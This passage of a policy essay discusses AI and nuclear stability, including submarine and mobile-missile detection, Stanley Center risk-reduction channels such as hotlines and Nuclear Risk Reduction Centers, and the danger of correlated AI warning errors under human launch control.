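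The pressure to strike first in a crisis returns as soon as a government believes that an enemy can find its submarines, even if it has not lost any. In *Introduction*, written without Loehrke, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) wrote that governments might react by planning to launch on warning, use nuclear weapons earlier in a war, or let commanders in the field fire without further orders. All three would make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake. The 2020 chapter had warned that countries with small arsenals might favor first use or "fail-deadly" doctrines, which allow retaliation even if an attack has cut off the leadership.

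So far the evidence is against a breakthrough in detecting submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez judged it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades.

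Horowitz gave some of the practical reasons. Underwater drones have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but their size limits their power, and sending information through water is hard. Even watching the narrow passages that some submarines must use would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would also have to improve.

David Stupples, an electronics professor, was more worried. According to Asia Times, he argued that AI could make the oceans transparent by combining data from many kinds of sensors and learning to predict where submarines would go. But AI can only combine what the sensors detect, so it will not help much if Sanchez is right that the newer sensors add little. Sanchez's conclusion is more secure for current submarines and the near future than for coming decades, because the longer forecast also assumes that nobody will invent a much better sensor.

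The conclusion also applies only to submarines that are hard to find now, and China's may not be. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's six missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. This weakness does not depend on AI, but it makes China rely more on its mobile launchers.

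Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they can move after someone has seen them. A launcher traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could be 20 kilometers away after half an hour, anywhere in an area of more than 1,250 square kilometers. If a weapon arrives within five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometers. Faster weapons therefore matter as much as better detection. Horowitz noted that an attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at once and get their positions to the weapons before the launchers moved. A weapon that can change course in flight would reduce this problem, but only if the tracking continued until it hit.

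Governments are trying to find mobile missiles with AI anyway. According to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States, China and Russia were using the search as a test case for military AI, partly because none wanted to fall behind. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* treats the danger as serious, but the requirements it lists for a successful attack are demanding. The attacker would have to overcome several defenses at once, preventing a launch on warning and destroying the submarines and the mobile launchers, with little time between the first explosion and the last.

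Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expected new technologies to help states track hidden forces, but also to help defenders deceive an enemy and keep communications and warning systems working. If a state had three convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker who could not tell them apart would need four times as many weapons. Trinkunas and Lin suggested feeding false signals to an enemy's sensors or corrupting the data used to train its AI. They compared this to the protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 who pointed lasers at surveillance cameras. An attacker who suspected such tricks could not be sure of having found all the defender's forces.

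But the defender could not be sure the tricks had worked. Horowitz argued that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, countries with quiet submarines can most safely wait and check a warning. Trinkunas and Lin again suggested that the United States could eliminate its land-based missiles and wait out an attack. Evidence on submarine detection supports this for the United States, but China would take a larger risk by adopting the same policy with its current submarines.

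## Nuclear risk reduction and emerging technology since 2020

A leader who waits to check a warning of attack needs a way to ask the other government about it. Much of the Stanley Center's nuclear program since 2020 has dealt with communication channels for this purpose. They are a form of nuclear risk reduction, which covers practical measures, such as hotlines and notifications, that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the United States and Russia without formal limits on their nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. A new treaty could take years to negotiate, so the Union of Concerned Scientists urged the two governments to work on risk reduction in the meantime.

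Loehrke runs this program, but other people signed its papers and stories, so the arguments in them are not necessarily his.

### A hotline for when everything else fails

In October 2019, two months after the UN workshop on military AI, the Stanley Center helped organize a workshop at Stanford on how leaders could talk during a nuclear crisis if their normal systems failed. *Last Chance* (2020), a paper by staff of the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, proposed a new hotline called CATALINK. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, had suggested the idea earlier that year.

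CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines by giving each leader a simple device, the "puck", connected to a network that could keep passing messages without mains power, mobile service or the internet. Ordinary government systems contain chips and software from so many suppliers that nobody can rule out sabotage. CATALINK would therefore use as few components as possible, and an international group would build it with open-source technology so that rival governments could trust it.

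Even a perfect hotline would be of little use to a president with four minutes to decide. *Last Chance* includes a reply from the analyst Paul Davis, who argued that short decision times are a policy choice because governments could agree to give up launch on warning. Loehrke and his co-editors made a similar recommendation for the United States in their book the same year.

### How a risk reduction center works

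Most messages between Washington and Moscow about nuclear forces are routine, and Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle many of them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up the centers. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defense. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, co-wrote a Stanley Center paper describing the centers (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

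Under a 1988 agreement, Russia must notify the United States before it tests a long-range ballistic missile. Staff in Moscow enter the details in an agreed format and send them to Washington, where staff on duty day and night translate the message immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. When American sensors detect the launch, officers can already know what it is. No senior official has to decide whether to make a phone call. The staff also test the line every two hours.

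The channel kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The two countries exchanged 2,073 New START notifications that year, up from 1,704 in 2021. Loehrke pointed out this "interesting 2022 uptick" in an October 2023 post, evidently about Gottemoeller and Zhukov's paper. But the 2022 total was lower than in any year from 2017 to 2020, so the increase looks more like a partial recovery than a special effort to reassure. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notifications that June. Both governments said they would keep announcing missile launches under the separate 1988 agreement.

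It is hard to show that the centers have prevented anything. Gottemoeller and Zhukov rely on two episodes. On September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia." In 1995, by contrast, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they would soon launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the military. Russian early warning crews detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

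Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian center would have prevented the 1995 scare. This is plausible because the center is inside the defense ministry, but someone there would still have had to tell the early warning crews. The 2001 message shows that the channel can carry reassurance in an emergency, though Russia might have read the alert correctly without it.

The centers also cannot stop one government from trying to frighten another, as Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine showed. They can establish who sent a message, but not whether it is true. Gottemoeller and Zhukov consider a trustworthy source more valuable now that generative AI is adding to disinformation. For example, a fake recording of a commander announcing a nuclear alert would be easier to dismiss if the commander's government promptly denied it through a channel that its rival already used every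 day.

They also want Britain, France and China to set up centers, which would begin by sending notices of ballistic missile launches. China would probably be the hardest to persuade. Its government is not used to routine communications without constant oversight by senior officials, but risk reduction centers work quickly because they do not need that oversight.

Routine contact can also outlast a political break. In a story published by the Stanley Center (2023), William Moon, who managed American help for securing Russian nuclear warheads, recalled phoning a Russian general every two weeks. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, Russia cut off relations with the United States, but the calls continued because they concerned work the Russians wanted. The general told Moon that technical work would stop for one month and senior exchanges for three, so Moon could tell the Pentagon and the White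 House that the break was temporary.

### What practitioners remember

Moon's account is part of *Adventures in Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a Stanley Center project that collects first-person stories and brings the people who tell them together with younger specialists. An earlier version of the project's website listed Loehrke and Luisa Kenausis as contacts. The project held an event in Tbilisi, Georgia, from October 30 to November 2, 2023. Loehrke posted from the event, referring to "our project" and crediting Nickolas Roth as a co-organizer. One session covered Operation Auburn Endeavor, which removed weapons-usable uranium from Georgia in 1998.

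Robert Hamilton's story in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022) illustrates what the project is trying to preserve. Hamilton, a US Army officer who specialized in Russia, joined the American-led coalition against the Islamic State in 2017. Russian troops were also in Syria, fighting for its government. One night that year, the Russian commander phoned the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, and said Russia would attack the American base at al-Tanf unless the Americans left within 48 hours. Townsend replied, "Are we going to talk or are we going to fight?" The Russian commander said he preferred to talk, and Russia did not attack.

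A young airman on night duty in Qatar had interpreted the call. Townsend decided he needed interpreters in the room with him, so they could exchange glances and mute the phone to discuss what the Russians meant. He brought in Hamilton to run a small team that included four interpreters. The team had to keep ground forces apart, which was harder than separating aircraft because nobody knew where all the armed groups were. Russian forces sometimes fired just in front of America's Syrian partners to stop their advance. They also crossed the Euphrates, the agreed dividing line, the night before talks about moving that line.

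Officers worked out new lines at those talks and a later round, both in Amman. Their governments had not approved the final agreement by the time Hamilton left, but both sides mostly respected it. A historian who studied only signed agreements would miss this one, and would probably not learn why an interpreter's seating matters.

Hamilton's broader conclusions are less certain. He argues that the Russian military backs down when the United States has a clear interest that it will fight for. The al-Tanf call fits this argument. His other example is an attack in February 2018 by Russian mercenaries and Syrian forces on a base with American advisers. The United States had warned the Russian headquarters that it would defend the base, but the attackers came anyway and American forces killed hundreds of them. The Russian military disowned the attack and did not retaliate, so the threat may have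 limited the fighting even though it did not prevent the attack.

Personal accounts like this are more useful when an interviewer can press for details and compare them with other people's memories. In November 2025 the Stanley Center and the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, trained nineteen researchers and analysts in oral history at a workshop in Istanbul. Fargnoli explains in *BASIC and Stanley Center Host Oral History Training Workshop* that secrecy and political sensitivity keep much of what practitioners know from being written down. Shanna Farrell, an oral historian at the University of California, Berkeley, taught the participants how to design interviews and handle sensitive information and conflicting recollections.

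Each participant then had to interview a practitioner. The Stanley Center's online collection, *Adventures in Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), now has more than twenty oral histories alongside the earlier stories and podcasts. In one podcast, a speaker remembers sitting on a Soviet launch tube and using a Geiger counter to confirm that a warhead was underneath. The narrators include Dimitry Zarechnak, who interpreted for President Ronald Reagan.

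### Training people to use new technology

The program also trains people to investigate nuclear weapons with public information. It held a meeting called "Open Source Intelligence IRL", where analysts chose specific nuclear questions, designed the research and tried to answer them together. Stanley Center staff introduced participants to ethics at a July 2025 course, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*. The second course, in Montreal, taught satellite image analysis to more than two dozen people from countries including the United States and China, according to the federation's *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp*.

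Another part of the program, the Accelerator Initiative, supports women and nonbinary people early in their careers in nuclear, international security or technology policy. Like the UN workshop, it brings together nuclear specialists and people who know the technology.

The Stanley Center's *Nuclear Weapons* warns that emerging technologies "intensify risks to international peace and security," but it does not name the technologies or explain how they do this.

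### The trouble with "such as"

In a thread on the social media site Bluesky on November 16, 2024, Loehrke made fun of the common habit of listing emerging technologies instead of defining the term. He wrote that authors who discuss these technologies and nuclear policy have trouble defining their terms, so "we employ the 'Such as.'" He called the result "a rowdy collection of mostly unrelated technologies." Later posts gave examples, including an "AI + bio" version, one that involved space, and one that "goes quantum."

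Loehrke's "we" was fair. *Last Chance*, which his employer had helped write, warned of new threats from "cyberwarfare, autonomous vehicles, and artificial intelligence."

The posts do not explain why such lists are a problem, but two technologies that often appear on them illustrate it. An AI early-warning system could mistake something harmless for an attack. Better testing and separate sensors would help, and a system that worked perfectly would make both sides safer. An AI system for finding submarines is most dangerous when it works well, because the other side may lose its second-strike capability. Remedies for that danger include quieter submarines and decoys, while better testing might make it worse.

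A hypersonic glide missile does not need AI. It flies lower than a ballistic missile and can change course, so ground radar detects it later and the defender cannot be sure where it is going. Governments could count these missiles, limit their number and announce tests through a risk reduction center. These measures would not help much with AI algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to inspect.

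Grouping technologies can still be useful when an author explains how they work together, as better detection and faster missiles do against mobile launchers.

### Whether human control is enough

On the day of Loehrke's thread, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Loehrke's posts do not mention the meeting. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treated the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Paul Scharre, who wrote the American paper for the UN workshop, and Michael Depp later called China's commitment "a valuable first step" in *War on the Rocks* but said much work remained.

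The statement addressed the fear that leaders might let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, which Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, described as the first worry that occurs to most people. A leader who keeps that decision can still base it on what a machine reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear systems for decades. It predicts that their use will grow because newer AI can quickly assess huge amounts of intelligence.

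Suppose, again with arbitrary numbers, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the system sounds the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 percent. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

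But if one AI model processes the data for both systems, and a flaw in it always makes them raise the same false alarms, the second report adds no information and the chance is still about 1 percent. The president would see two matching warnings in either case, and might reasonably order a launch. If the alarm were false, that launch would start a war by mistake, even though a human had made the decision, as Biden and Xi wanted.

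Governments could reduce this danger by using different software for different sensors and telling leaders which reports share a source. They could also avoid policies that force a decision within minutes. A message from the other government denying an attack, sent through a risk reduction center, would give the president another source, but a government that was attacking would also deny it.
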